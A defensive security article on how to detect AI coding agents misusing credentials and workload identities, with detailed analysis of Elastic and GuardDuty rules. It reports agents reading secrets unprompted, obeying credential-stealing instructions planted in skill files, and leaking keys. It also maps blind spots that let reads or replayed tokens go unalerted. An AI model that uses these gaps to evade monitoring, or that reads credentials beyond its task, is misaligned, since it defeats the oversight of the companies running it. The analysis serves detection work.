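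Ordinary software's access pattern soon becomes regular. A controller, a program that keeps part of a cluster in its intended state, usually reads the same few kinds of resource repeatedly, and Elastic's multi-resource rule relies on that regularity. A coding agent may fix a test in the morning and investigate a failed deployment in the afternoon, so it can keep triggering burst rules long after its first week.

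Rules that alert on first occurrences have the opposite problem. Once an agent makes the identity call every day, the call is part of the baseline, and the AWS rule won't alert if a planted instruction later causes the agent to make it for an attacker. Elastic suggests handling false alarms from this rule with exceptions that preferably combine a user agent with a network address, which is safer than exempting a whole identity. But these exceptions will still suppress the alert when the approved agent is misused from its usual address.

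An agent on a developer's laptop may never look new. If it uses the developer's login and copy of kubectl, the cluster records a familiar person, client and address. Giving each agent its own identity would help, because it would have its own baseline and a security team could write down what its job requires, but this would also bring back the noisy first week for every new agent.

### Why most alerts are false

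Even an accurate rule can produce mostly false alerts if misuse is rare. In a hypothetical example, a large company runs 20,000 agent sessions a day, 2 of which involve misuse. A rule detects 90% of misuse sessions and wrongly alerts on 1% of harmless ones.

On an average day, the rule detects 90% of the 2 misuse sessions, or 1.8, and alerts on 1% of the 19,998 harmless sessions, or about 200. About 0.9% of the alerts are therefore real (1.8 out of 201.8). If an analyst spends five minutes on each alert, reviewing them takes almost 17 hours a day and finds fewer than two cases.

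Changing the rule's accuracy shows where improvement matters:

| Misuse detected | Harmless sessions flagged | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 1.8 | 200 | 0.9% |
| 100% | 1% | 2 | 200 | 1% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 1.8 | 20 | 8% |
| 90% | 0.01% | 1.8 | 2 | 47% |

Perfect detection barely changes the result, because the false alerts come from harmless sessions. To make about half the alerts real, the company would have to cut false alarms to roughly one in 10,000 harmless sessions. That would be hard for privilege discovery. If one agent session in ten makes an identity call for good reasons, a rule that alerts on every such call starts with a false-alarm rate of about 10%, ten times the rate in the example.

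At a smaller company with the same rates, the same share of alerts would be real, but there would be far fewer to check. At 200 sessions a day, the company would see about two false alerts daily, which one person can handle, and a case of misuse about every 50 days. Whether a rule is worth running on its own therefore depends partly on how many sessions it covers.

Published rules don't include the figures this calculation needs. Elastic gives many of its rules a noise label, which its *Prebuilt rule components* defines as the typical volume of alerts across customers' deployments, so a rule with little noise can still be wrong nearly every time it fires. The AWS burst rule is labeled "Medium", and the rule for server roles is labeled "Unknown", which usually means it is new or runs in too few places to classify. A company has to measure its own false-alarm rate by running a rule for a few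 weeks and checking a sample of the alerts.

In the example, a single alert raises the chance that a session involves misuse from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 110. That is far too low to justify shutting the session down, but high enough to make the alert useful alongside a second signal, such as the same session opening a credential file a minute later.

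## Secret reads: opening credentials the task does not need

An agent opening a credential file is a stronger warning than a permission look-up, but it doesn't prove misuse. The access is a secret read only if it yields a secret, and it is misuse only if the task doesn't need that secret. The file's name doesn't establish either condition. A `.env` file may hold only a port number and a logging level, and a page of deployment notes may hold a server's root password.

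### Necessary, incidental and purposeful reads

Reading a secret is necessary if the agent can't do the job without the value. If a service can't log in to its database and a developer asks why, the agent may have to compare the password in the service's settings with the one in the secrets store. Such cases are less common than they seem, because usually a program, not the model, needs the secret. For example, a database migration tool can load the password from its environment and connect without printing it.

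In an incidental read, the agent opens something for another reason and finds a secret in it. For example, it might search a repository for a server's address and get a matching line that also contains the login, or print every environment variable to check a single path.

In a purposeful read, the agent looks for a credential that the task doesn't need. It may be following a planted instruction or a hostile operator's orders. It may also do this unprompted, for example when its own account lacks a permission and it searches the disk for a key to an account with that permission.

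As with permission look-ups, the surrounding log entries are the best clue to whether a read was deliberate. A search for common key names across the whole home directory suggests that it was, as does a credential read straight after a refused request. If the task didn't need the secret, the clean-up is the same either way, because a copy has left the place where its owner kept it.

In a November 2026 case described in *'I leaked secrets'* (Udinmwen, 2026), a coding assistant couldn't find its configuration file during a routine code review, so it collected all the environment variables on the computer and exposed live passwords. Over ten sessions, it repeatedly read entire configuration files, and the leaked material included production passwords and tokens for a human resources system. Udinmwen connects this with agents' lack of institutional memory. A warning in one session doesn't help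 in the next unless somebody writes it down where the harness will load it.

The case originated with NordLayer, a network security company that has a direct interest in it because it sells AI Scout. This product monitors how employees use AI tools and, according to TechRadar's *'What companies are facing today is an AI zoo'*, can warn about, redact or block sensitive prompts before they leave the company. The story is plausible, since printing all the variables is an ordinary way to look for a missing setting. The assistant's confession is weak evidence, because a model can apologise fluently for things it never did. The tool calls and their output are much better evidence.

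### Where secrets lie

| Place | How a value reaches the agent | Best record of the read |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration files, such as `.env` or a cloud credentials file | The harness's file reader, a search or a shell command | File events from the endpoint sensor, if it collects them |
| Environment variables | A command or script prints them | Tool output, which most logs omit |
| The operating system's key store | A request to a system service, sometimes with a prompt to the user | Endpoint telemetry for the program that asked |
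| A cloud secrets store | A request under the agent's cloud identity | Control-plane audit log, which names the secret but omits its value |
| Shell history | The agent opens the list of past commands, some with passwords typed into them | File events |
| The agent's own settings, transcripts and memory files | The harness loads them, or the agent opens them | File events, though few rules cover these files |

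The agent's own settings are the newest of these places. When Claude Code asks to run a shell command, the user can choose not to be asked again. The harness then saves the exact command, including any password in it, to `.claude/settings.local.json` in the project folder, according to *Your AI coding assistant just shipped your API keys* by the AI security company Lakera. Lakera checked about 46,500 packages on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript software. It found 428 copies of this file, 33 of which contained credentials, according to SecurityBrief US.

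Apiiro, which sells application security, later searched GitHub and found 104,185 public copies of the file. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub* reports that these exposed 2,539 secrets in 1,994 repositories, including an administrator's cloud key and the password of a production database. Claude Code tries to keep the file out of version control by adding it to the developer's global Git ignore list. But that list stays on one machine, so it doesn't protect copies of the project elsewhere, and it has no effect on a file that somebody has already committed.

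Boris Cherny, who leads development of Claude Code, replied that the file isn't meant for version control and that developers had created and added it by hand, according to *Claude Code помог опубликовать тысячи паролей и ключей доступа на GitHub* (2026). But Apiiro also found that Claude co-authored the commit that included the file in 539 of 1,105 affected repositories, which is hard to reconcile with his account. Co-authorship doesn't establish who decided to include the file, but it does mean that an agent helped make about half of these commits.

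Secret scanners often miss such leaks. Apiiro found that two popular ones, Gitleaks and TruffleHog, mostly look for known key prefixes and long random strings. A password that a person chose and typed into a database command looks like any other word.

MCP configuration files have a similar problem, because the instructions for many MCP servers tell users to put credentials there. GitGuardian, which sells secret scanning, counted more than 24,000 secrets exposed in these files, according to TechRadar's *Over 29 million secrets were leaked on GitHub in 2025*.

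### How one value becomes many copies

A secret that stays in a program's memory disappears when the program ends. A secret in a tool result lasts much longer:

1. The harness adds the tool's output to the conversation, so the value becomes part of the model's context.
2. The harness sends the conversation to the model's provider to get the next step. Codex resends the whole prompt each time, so a key that the agent reads in its third tool call goes out again with every later request, unless the harness shortens the conversation.
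3. The harness saves the result in the session transcript on disk. A company that exports tool output or full requests has a further copy in its collector.
4. The model may repeat the value in a script, a commit or a note for a later session. Apiiro found secrets in published chat transcripts, memory files and handover notes.

GitGuardian's figures are consistent with the last step. Commits made with Claude Code leaked secrets at a rate of about 3.2%, twice the GitHub-wide baseline, according to TechRadar. The comparison doesn't isolate the agent's effect, because people who rely on an agent may also be less experienced at handling secrets, and some will have pasted the key into the prompt themselves.

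Once a provider receives a key in a request, the key's owner no longer controls every copy, even though the provider hasn't stolen it and the customer's contract normally limits what the provider may keep. Deleting the original file doesn't remove the other copies, so the safe response is to revoke the key and issue a new one.

### Elastic's sensitive-file rule, condition by condition

Elastic's *GenAI Process Accessing Sensitive Files* (2025) is the published rule that most directly addresses this stage. Elastic rates it high-severity and updated it in September 2026. The rule triggers an alert only when a file event passes tests on the event type, the program and the file.

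Elastic's rule can trigger only when a process successfully opens, creates or modifies a file. On Linux, Elastic's sensor supplies only creation events for this rule, and Elastic notes that it hasn't yet implemented access events. An agent in a Linux container can therefore read an existing credentials file without triggering the rule. Most cloud workloads run on Linux, so the rule misses these reads by a large share of unattended agents.

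The rule matches only processes with a listed name, and the list covers about 20 AI tools, including Claude, Codex, Cursor and Copilot. The query checks the name of the process that accesses the file and has no condition on the parent process, so it misses files opened by a child process. If Claude Code opens the file with its built-in reader, the process is `claude` and the rule can fire. If the model uses the shell tool to display the file, a small system utility opens it, and that utility isn't on the list. The rule also misses a file opened by a Python script that the agent has written. Elastic's January 2026 version had no parent condition either.

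Names cause other mismatches, since an agent that runs inside Node.js may appear as `node`. The fourth version of Elastic's rule had a special clause for one such agent, OpenClaw, but the September query no longer includes it. Cursor and Zed can also cause false alarms because they are complete code editors, and a developer who opens a credentials file by hand in one of them may trigger an alert.

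The file must have one of about 25 names. These include browsers' password and cookie stores, Apple's keychains, Azure token files and any file called `credentials`, the name AWS uses. The list also includes shell startup files such as `.zshrc`, because attackers can edit them to run code at each login. It doesn't include `.env` files, shell history, SSH private keys or Claude Code's local settings. The rule's description mentions SSH keys, but the only SSH file in the query is `known_hosts`, which lists servers the user has connected to and normally contains no secret.

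A final clause exempts files named `Local State` in certain Windows folders. Many desktop programs built on browser technology store their own data in a file of that name, and opening it would otherwise trigger the rule.

Applied to some ordinary cases, the conditions give these results:

| What happens | Does the rule match? |
|---|---|
| On a Mac, Claude Code's own file reader opens the AWS `credentials` file | Yes |
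| On a Mac, Claude Code's shell tool displays the same file | No, a child process opens it |
| On Linux, Claude Code's own file reader opens the same file | No, the sensor reports no event |
| On a Mac, Claude Code's own file reader opens a project's `.env` file | No, the name isn't on the list |
| On a Mac, a developer asks Claude Code to correct a setting in `.zshrc`, and it does | Yes |

Elastic's rule has no condition about the agent's task, so it raises the same alert when a developer asks for help replacing an expired AWS key as when an agent obeys a planted instruction. Elastic leaves the analyst to tell these cases apart, and suggests checking whether the same process opened several sensitive folders in a row.

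### The companion rule for descendants

Elastic has another rule that does use process ancestry, Elastic's *Elastic Defend Alerts from GenAI Utility or Descendant* (2026). It doesn't examine file events. It takes alerts that Elastic Defend, the company's endpoint sensor, has already raised for some other reason, and checks whether they came from a coding agent's process tree:

1. The query collects recent process events in which the parent is a known AI tool, and notes that tool's unique process identifier.
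2. It compares those identifiers with the recorded ancestors of every process that has caused a Defend alert. A script three levels below the harness can therefore match, although the rule's description mentions only the AI tool and its direct children.
3. It discards nine named detections.
4. It groups the remaining alerts by machine and AI tool, and fires if a group contains at least two different detections.

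Elastic gives the result its highest severity, critical. Elastic's published query for an earlier version, from around March 2026, passed on each matching alert without grouping them. The new threshold should cut noise, since builds and package installations set off single detections all the time. One suspicious act is also no longer enough to trigger the rule, which now needs two detections within the nine minutes of data that each run examines.

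So the companion rule still misses a child process that opens one credentials file and does nothing else. One of the nine discarded detections is called "Credential Access via GenAI Tool Descendant". Judging by its name, this separate endpoint rule covers that case, and Elastic probably discards it here because it already raises its own alert. A security team that depends on the endpoint rule should test it, for example by putting a fake credentials file on a test machine, having the agent read it once with the file reader and once through the shell, and checking which alerts arrive.

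### Why environment variables and partial reads are harder to detect

A new process normally receives a copy of its parent's environment variables. It can then read them from its own memory without opening a file, contacting a server or starting another program. If the agent runs a separate utility to list the variables, endpoint telemetry records that utility. But if a script reads them itself, the telemetry records only that the script started, and that record looks the same whether the script reads a time zone or a production password.

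The tool-call log is only slightly more useful. It may contain a command that lists environment variables, but without the output an investigator can't tell whether any of them held a secret. Prevention is easier than detection, because a developer can start the agent from a session without production credentials. In the November case, the assistant could then have printed every variable without exposing a production credential.

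A file event records that a program opened a file, but usually not which lines it read or passed on. An agent that searches a project for "timeout" may open a settings file and return one harmless line, and a search for "password" can produce the same event for that file. The tool-call log may contain the search term, but usually not the matching lines.

A rule based on file access also flags careful agents. A well-written script can confirm that a key exists, or list setting names with their values masked, without passing the secret to the model. The rule counts this good practice as a secret read, and only the tool's output can show that it wasn't one.

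### How readily agents follow an instruction to take credentials

Incidental reads happen without anyone asking for the secret, but Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents*, tested what happens when a skill file that the agent has reason to trust contains a request for it. A skill is a folder of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a particular kind of job, and developers often download skills from public collections.

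The researchers took 471 Linux commands from Atomic Red Team, a public library of small attack tests sorted by ATT&CK tactic. Six language models each wrote a harmless-sounding description for every command, which produced 2,826 skill files. Each file presented its command as a required preparation step. The researchers then put each file in a repository and asked an agent to build a simple web app there.

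They tested Gemini CLI with the gemini-3-flash model and Qwen Code with qwen3-coder-plus, the agents available at Transurban. Both ran with every action approved in advance and a 120-second limit. A panel of three language models judged the transcripts of 5,629 completed runs. A run counted as "exploited" if the agent said it would run the command or confirmed that it had.

| ATT&CK tactic of the command | Both agents | Gemini CLI | Qwen Code |
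|---|---|---|---|
| Privilege Escalation | 86.6% | 95.5% | 77.7% |
| Credential Access | 83.6% | 97.1% | 70.1% |
| Exfiltration (sending data out) | 67.2% | 95.5% | 38.5% |
| All 11 tactics | – | 96.1% | 74.0% |

Qwen Code was much less likely to send data out than to collect credentials. An agent that refuses to upload a key may still have read it and passed it to the model's provider.

"Exploited" is a strong word for what the study measured, because the researchers could confirm that the command ran in only one of the 5,629 runs. They attribute this to the short time limit and the restrictive sandbox, which is reasonable, but the percentages still describe stated intentions. They also call their rates a lower bound on the risk of skill files, but that doesn't follow for completed attacks, because some agents that announced a command might have failed to run it or stopped on reading it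 again.

The figure for Qwen Code is also less certain than the one for Gemini CLI. The three judges' individual rates for Qwen were 22.4%, 72.3% and 94.8%. They differed because Qwen often mentioned the preparation step without committing to it. One of the researchers checked a sample and got 70.9%, close to the panel's majority vote.

Agents identified the step as a threat and declined it in only 112 runs, or 1.99%. In most of the other runs that didn't count as exploited, the agent never mentioned the step, or mentioned it and went on with the web app. Qwen Code also skipped it 74 times as irrelevant to the task. A company therefore can't count on the agent to flag the threat. Elastic's file rule wouldn't make up for this, since a command from a skill file normally runs through the shell, where a child process opens the credentials. Yang and colleagues suggest scanning skills before the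 agent loads them, but they haven't measured how well this would work.

### What stolen AI credentials are worth

Criminals now target keys for AI services, which let them use expensive models at the owner's expense. In September 2026, Google's threat intelligence group reported that more buyers were seeking stolen AI accounts, more sellers were offering them, and the average advertised price per account had more than doubled during the year. Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale* summarises the report and adds that thieves have begun to search the configuration files of AI development tools. Apiiro and GitGuardian found many secrets in those files.

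Google also described criminals who use agents to steal secrets. One attacker broke into a company's cloud systems and used a coding chatbot to set up a group of agents there that followed written playbooks. The attacker planned, built and ran the campaign in less than six hours and obtained thousands of other organisations' credentials. The requests came from the hacked company's network addresses, so a rule that flags unfamiliar addresses would have been of little use to the targets. Google separately found an exposed criminal server with more than 23,800 harvested secrets, including keys for cloud and AI services.

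Coding assistants can be tools in such thefts as well as targets. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) reports on DUSTMAKER, a credential stealer designed for build pipelines that a criminal group spreads through tampered software packages. It also plants material in the workspaces of AI assistants, so a company that finds it has to check the assistants' instruction files as well as replace the stolen keys.

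METR, a research organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, left an agent dashboard exposed. An attacker found the dashboard, asked the agent for the key it used with its model provider, and got the key, then used it for about three weeks. According to Biometric Update, METR estimated that the model credits consumed would have been worth about $600,000, or nearly $30,000 a day.

The agent could read its own key and would repeat it to anyone who asked, so the attacker didn't need a planted file or access to anyone's laptop. A short-lived token would have reduced the loss. A spending limit or an alarm on the key's usage might have too, and neither depends on detecting the read.

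## Workload identity misuse: acting as the program one runs in

The attacker who copied METR's key could use it for about three weeks. A workload identity reduces this risk because its credentials usually expire within hours. The platform renews them automatically, so nobody has to store a permanent key. But any program inside the workload can normally use these credentials, so a coding agent running there can misuse the identity without stealing anything.

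### How a program gets its identity

On an AWS virtual server (an EC2 instance), the identity is a role that an administrator has attached to the server. A program gets the role's credentials from the instance metadata service, at an address reachable only from the server. According to AWS's *Retrieve security credentials from instance metadata*, the response contains an access key, a secret key, a session token and an expiry time. AWS makes new credentials available at least five minutes before the old ones expire. Most programs rely on AWS's command-line client and software libraries to fetch the credentials automatically. The credentials also work away from the server, and AWS notes that they are valid worldwide, whichever region issued them.

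Kubernetes gives each pod a signed token for its service account, according to Kubernetes' *Managing Service Accounts*. The cluster puts the token in a file when it creates the pod, unless an administrator has turned this off. The token lasts one hour by default, and the kubelet, a program on each of the cluster's machines, replaces it before it expires. It contains the names of the service account, the pod and the machine. When a program presents the token, the cluster checks the signature and confirms that the pod still exists. If nobody chooses an account for a pod, it gets its namespace's default account, according to Kubernetes' *Service Accounts*, so unrelated programs can share an identity.

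Build services can issue each job a signed token, which typically contains the repository and branch names. The job presents the token to a cloud provider, which checks the signature and returns temporary credentials for a role. On AWS, CloudTrail records this exchange as `AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity`. Pods on Amazon's Kubernetes service can use the same operation to exchange a service-account token for an AWS role's credentials. With these tokens, a company doesn't have to keep a cloud key in its build system, but an agent running inside the job can usually make the same exchange or use credentials the job has already received.

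### Use in place, replay and minting

A request is misuse if it falls outside the purpose the identity was issued for, even if the identity's permissions allow it. Suppose a build job has an AWS role for uploading finished packages, but the role can also read the customer database. An agent in the job misuses the role if it reads the database, although AWS will allow the request.

The credentials identify the program, and the cloud provider looks up what that program may do. The credentials have no field for their purpose, so an investigator has to find it elsewhere, such as in the deployment's documentation or the user's prompt. A default account shared by several programs may have no single purpose to compare a request with.

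Misuse can take three forms:

- **Use in place:** the agent stays inside the workload and makes requests with the workload's own credentials.
- **Replay:** somebody copies the credentials and uses them on another machine.
- **Minting:** somebody creates new tokens, often for a different identity, using either a permission to issue tokens or the key that signs them.

They leave different evidence in the control-plane audit log:

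| Form | Identity in the log | Source address | Entry for a new token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use in place | The workload's own | The usual one | None |
| Replay | The workload's own | Usually a new one | None |
| Minting with a permission | The requester's, then the new token's | Usual or new | Yes |
| Minting with a signing key | Whichever identity the forger chose | Usual or new | None |

Replay is the easiest form to detect because the log records the source address of every request, and a server's address rarely changes without a reason. Use in place changes none of the fields that identify the caller, so the only unusual thing is the request itself, which the identity has permission to make. This is a particular problem with coding agents because an agent inside the workload doesn't need to copy the credentials anywhere. Replay mostly happens when the agent sends them to an attacker,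 or when an attacker breaks in and takes them.

Some replay is also hard to detect. Two machines behind the same gateway can have the same source address in the log, so using a copied credential on one can look much like using the original on the other.

### Rules that look for replay

GuardDuty has several findings for replay. AWS's *GuardDuty IAM finding types* describes one for the use of a server's temporary credentials outside AWS and another for their use from a different AWS account. Similar findings cover container tasks in ECS, Amazon's own container service, and one also covers Lambda functions, short programs that AWS runs on demand. The ECS coverage dates from July 2026, according to Usuda (2026), in *[Update] Amazon GuardDuty Can Now Detect Misuse of Leaked Amazon ECS Credentials*.

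These findings have high severity by default and apply to any AWS request, whereas Elastic's rule for a server's role on a new network covers only identity checks. As described, they don't cover credentials that somebody moves to another machine in the same AWS account. If a remote machine keeps using the credentials, GuardDuty eventually treats the activity as normal and stops reporting it. This is convenient for a company that routes its traffic through its own offices, but somebody has to investigate the first alert promptly.

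Elastic's *AWS Access Token Used from Multiple Addresses* detects replay only for IAM users, the long-standing accounts that AWS customers create for people and some programs, though its name suggests broader coverage. It excludes sessions under a role, so it doesn't cover the temporary credentials that a server or container receives. The rule fires only when, within a 30-minute window, the same access key is used from at least two addresses, cities and network operators, with requests to at least two AWS services.

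Elastic's *AWS AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity from Kubernetes SA and External ASN* (2026) is a detection rule for stolen Kubernetes tokens. It raises a high-severity alert when a service account exchanges its token for an AWS role from a network that doesn't belong to Amazon. Company proxies and VPNs can cause false alarms. The rule checks only the exchange, so it doesn't detect a thief who copies the AWS credentials after the pod has made the exchange itself.

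Elastic's *AWS Rare Source AS Organization Activity* (2026) compares an identity's usual networks with its rare ones. For an alert, the identity must have at least 100 successful requests from a few large cloud providers, and no more than 1% of its requests may come from anywhere else. Those rare requests must include at least two kinds of sensitive operation, such as listing secrets and reading one. A thief can prevent the alert by making enough requests from the new network to exceed the 1% limit.

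### The intrusion Sysdig recorded in May 2026

A real attack shows how much these conditions matter. Clark (2026), in *AI agent at the wheel*, describes an intrusion on 10 May 2026 in which the attacker apparently left the later steps to an agent. Clark is director of threat research at Sysdig, a cloud security company. The attacker entered through a known flaw in marimo, a notebook program for Python, and took two cloud credentials from the server. Clark's timeline, in UTC, has these main events:

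| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 18:23:44 | The attacker first connects to the notebook |
| 18:24:14 | The search for credentials begins |
| 19:26:31 | The first AWS request uses a stolen key |
| 19:26:52 | The first request goes out for an SSH key in AWS's secrets store |
| 19:30:30 | The attacker first logs in to an SSH gateway server with that key |
| 19:32:23 | The last recorded database query runs |

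The attacker sent 12 AWS requests in 22 seconds through Cloudflare's network, from 11 IP addresses. A rule that counts requests per address would have detected almost nothing, since most addresses appeared only once. Grouping the requests by access key would have put them in at most two groups, because the attacker had only two credentials. The attacker then used eight short sessions on the gateway server to copy the structure and contents of an internal database in under two minutes.

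Clark says the whole attack took less than an hour, but his timeline covers almost 69 minutes. Most of that time passed before the first AWS request, and the attacker finished less than six minutes after it.

The evidence that an agent issued the commands is circumstantial but fairly strong. The commands printed separators between results and limited the length of the output, which suits a program that must read the results and choose the next step. Values from one result reappeared in later commands. One block of commands began with a comment in Chinese, which Clark translates as "See what else we can do." Clark accepts that a well-written script could have any one of the formatting features, but he relies on finding them all together within 113 seconds, in sessions spread over six addresses.

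Another of Clark's arguments is weaker. He says the attacker queried a table called `credential` after guessing what kind of application used the database. But the attacker had requested a list of the tables eight seconds earlier, and may have got the name from that list.

Clark doesn't say whether the stolen credentials were a workload's temporary ones or long-lived user keys. The attacker searched settings files, environment variables and AWS's credentials file, where developers often keep long-lived keys. If that is what the attacker found, this was the replay of a stored secret and not strictly workload identity misuse, but the requests would look similar in the log. The type of credential does affect which rules could have detected them:

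| Rule or finding | Credentials it covers | Would it match the 12 requests? |
|---|---|---|
| Elastic, several addresses | An IAM user's | Not on their own, because all 11 addresses belong to one network operator |
| Elastic, server role on a new network | A server role's | Yes, because the attacker began with an identity check |
| Elastic, rare network | Any identity's | Only if the identity also had at least 1,188 requests from large cloud providers |
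| GuardDuty, use outside AWS | Those of a server, ECS task or Lambda function | It should |

If the credentials belonged to an IAM user, the rule for detecting use from multiple addresses would therefore probably have missed a key used from 11 addresses. The rule could still have matched if the rightful owner had used the same key from another network and city at about the same time. However, the query ignores some of Amazon's own networks, and the legitimate program may well have been running on one of those.

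### Minted tokens and the requests that create them

A program with the right permission can request a token for another service account from a Kubernetes cluster. Elastic lists requests for storage drivers' service account tokens among the agent's actions in the Hugging Face intrusion. The cluster returns the token directly, so a rule that monitors token files won't detect the request, but the audit log records it as the creation of a token for a named service account.

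Elastic's *Kubernetes Service Account Token Created via TokenRequest API* raises a medium-severity alert on these entries, regardless of the client software. It excludes identities that routinely create tokens, such as the cluster's machines, the cloud provider's own services and every service account in the system namespace. The rule should be useful in a cluster where few other programs create tokens, but deployment tools that create them all day would make it noisy.

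Because this rule excludes machines, an agent that escapes from its container and takes over the machine's own identity can request tokens without triggering it. Under the Kubernetes design document *KEP-1205*, a machine may request tokens only for pods it is running, and the cluster ties each token to one of those pods, which limits the damage.

Kubernetes also lets investigators trace a token to its origin. *KEP-4193* describes a unique identifier for each token, a feature that became stable in version 1.32. The audit log records the identifier when the cluster issues the token and each time somebody uses it. An investigator can use the identifier from a suspicious request to find out who asked for the token, which is much more reliable than matching log entries by time. If the requester also used a token, the investigator can repeat the search until the chain reaches a person or a machine.

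The token also includes the name of the machine where the pod runs, which can help guard against replay. The cluster doesn't check that name when somebody presents the token, but an outside service can if it has another way to establish which machine is calling.

A stolen private signing key would be much worse, because an attacker could use it to create a token for any service account without contacting the cluster, leaving no creation entry. A token in use whose identifier matches no creation entry is a possible sign of this, but only if the cluster logs every creation and keeps the entries long enough. A coding agent in an ordinary pod shouldn't be able to reach this key, which belongs to the cluster's management system.

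AWS has a milder equivalent, in which a role can request new credentials for itself if its settings explicitly allow it. AWS says this is unnecessary in most cases because the server already receives the same credentials, so a server that suddenly starts doing it is worth investigating.

### Why use in place is hard to detect

When an agent misuses a server's role from that server, the caller's identity, address and credentials are all normal, so detection rules have to be based on the request itself. Some requests are suspicious from almost any server. Elastic's *AWS EC2 Instance Console Login via Assumed Role* detects a server's role signing in to AWS's web console, which is meant for people. Elastic's *AWS IAM Create User via Assumed Role on EC2 Instance* alerts when a server's role creates a new user account for the first time. Neither rule depends on the source address, so both can detect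 misuse from the server itself. But they cover only a few operations, and most misuse involves ordinary ones such as reading a file or a secret.

Elastic's detection rule *Kubernetes Secret Get or List from Node or Pod Service Account* matches when a pod's account or a machine reads or lists the cluster's stored secrets. It includes refused attempts and excludes well-known programs that need secrets for their work. Elastic still labels it high-noise. Helm, a tool for installing software on Kubernetes, can list secrets during a deployment, so an agent that deploys with Helm may trigger the rule while doing what its user asked.

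Elastic's rule for Google's Kubernetes service, *GKE Secret Access from Node or Denied Service Account*, has a lower noise rating of medium. It flags a pod's account only when the cluster denies the account's request for a secret. An agent that misuses a permission it already has is not denied, so the rule misses the successful reads that cause harm.

Another rule, Elastic's *Service Account Token or Certificate Access Followed by Kubernetes API Request*, combines evidence from inside the pod with the audit log. It looks for an interactive process that opens the pod's token file, followed by a request to the cluster from the same pod. Elastic describes an attacker who opens a shell in a container and uses the container's token to explore the cluster. Requiring an interactive process filters out ordinary programs, which open the same file whenever they need to contact the cluster. But a harness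 often runs commands without a terminal, so the sensor may not count an agent's commands as interactive, which makes the rule better suited to detecting a person typing in a container than an agent working there.

GuardDuty's anomaly findings are broader. Its model evaluates who made a request, where it came from and which operation it involved, and one finding covers unusual requests for secrets. When credentials are used in place, the caller and location are normal, so only the operation can stand out. That may be enough to detect misuse in a program with a fixed routine, but a coding agent may request a new secret simply because it has a new assignment. Another finding covers unusual data collection, but only through management operations, so reading individual stored files doesn't trigger it.

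### What a short lifetime limits

Suppose a token lasts 60 minutes and a thief copies it at minute 5. The copy works for another 55 minutes, and then the thief needs a new one. An agent inside the pod has no such limit, because the kubelet keeps replacing the token for as long as the pod runs. Shortening the lifetime affects only the thief:

| Who has access | With a 60-minute token | With a 10-minute token |
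|---|---|---|
| A thief who copies the token once, at minute 5 | 55 minutes | 5 minutes |
| An agent in a pod that runs for eight hours | 8 hours | 8 hours |

Even against thieves, the benefit of short-lived tokens depends on how quickly the thief works. In the Sysdig case, a 60-minute token taken at the start of the search would have expired at least two minutes before the first AWS request. But the attacker stayed on the server until about 18:38, and a fresh token taken at the end of that session would have remained valid until the database copy finished. An attacker who used the token immediately would have needed it for only six minutes.

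Kubernetes has no command to cancel one of these tokens early. Its documentation advises deleting the pod, after which the cluster stops accepting the pod's tokens. But a service that checks only a token's signature and expiry time will accept it until it expires. Deleting the pod also stops an agent running inside it but may destroy the agent's local transcript, so an investigator should copy the transcript first if time allows.

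If a minted token isn't tied to a pod, deleting the pod doesn't invalidate it. Administrators can also still create service-account tokens that never expire, and an agent that finds one has a credential as durable as the key METR lost. Kubernetes advises against these tokens unless short-lived ones won't work.

### Separate identities for agents

Giving each agent its own identity is the most useful remedy for agents that misuse a workload's identity from inside that workload. If an agent shares an account with a deployment program, a request for a database password could come from either. If the agent has its own account and its job is to fix tests, the same request from that account is suspicious. Separate identities also help with judging permission look-ups, and they let a company cut off the agent without stopping the deployment program.

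Kubernetes service accounts are designed to be easy to create for specific tasks, partly so that each workload can have only the permissions it needs. AWS's *IAM roles for Amazon EC2* similarly recommends limiting a role's permissions to its use case. Elastic recommends replacing stored keys in automation with signed-token exchange or short-lived keys. None of this advice is specific to coding agents, and an account that covers everything an agent might do in a month will allow far more than the agent needs at any one time.

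Giving each task its own identity would fit better. In Kubernetes, a company can run each agent session in its own pod, with a service account chosen for the job. The audit log records the pod's name along with the account, so investigators can trace every request to the cluster back to one session. This solves much of the problem of matching cloud logs to tool calls, although it doesn't identify the individual call. Deleting the pod when the session ends also makes the cluster reject any copied token tied to that pod.

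AWS offers something similar through session policies, which restrict a role's permissions for one set of temporary credentials. A harness could request credentials limited to the current task and pass only those to the agent. But if the agent runs on a server whose role has wider permissions, it can still fetch that role's credentials from the metadata service, so the company also has to block the agent's access to that service.

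## Lateral execution: causing code to run somewhere else

Lateral execution means causing code to run on another machine, in another workload or under another identity. Even an agent with narrow credentials may be able to do this, for example by logging in to another server, changing a file that a build server will run, or writing a request that somebody else's agent will follow.

### Lateral movement and lateral execution

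Security teams use "lateral movement" to mean an intruder moving from one system to another. It differs from lateral execution, which means causing code to run somewhere else, though an agent that logs in to a second server and starts a program there does both. An intruder who uses a stolen password to copy files from a shared drive has moved laterally without running any code on the file server. An agent that changes a build script can cause its code to run on the build server at the next build without ever connecting to that server.

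ATT&CK puts supply-chain compromise, which includes tampering with software that others install, under Initial Access because it is how the attacker gets into the victim's systems. Analysts who search only for alerts tagged Lateral Movement would therefore miss it.

Lateral execution takes three forms. In direct execution, the agent connects to another system and starts code there, for example by logging in remotely or creating a container. It may use its user's login or a token taken from a workload. In deferred execution, the agent changes something that another system runs later, such as a build file or a software package. In delegated execution, the agent writes text that another agent reads and acts on.

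Some similar behaviour falls outside the definition. If an agent edits a shell startup file on the developer's laptop, the code runs later but on the same machine and under the same account. ATT&CK calls this persistence. Many harnesses also let an agent delegate part of a job to subagents, which isn't lateral execution if the subagents share the agent's machine and account.

### A requested deployment

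Suppose a developer asks an agent to release a new version of a web service. The agent builds a container image and tells a Kubernetes cluster to run it, and the cluster starts it under the service's account. The agent has caused code to run on another machine, in another workload and under another identity. This meets every part of the definition, even though it is what the developer wanted.

Lateral execution can be legitimate, so an investigator has to compare the deployment with what the developer requested. The agent may have exceeded the request by releasing to production when the developer named the test cluster, starting an extra container nobody mentioned, or running the service under an administrator's account because the ordinary account lacked a permission.

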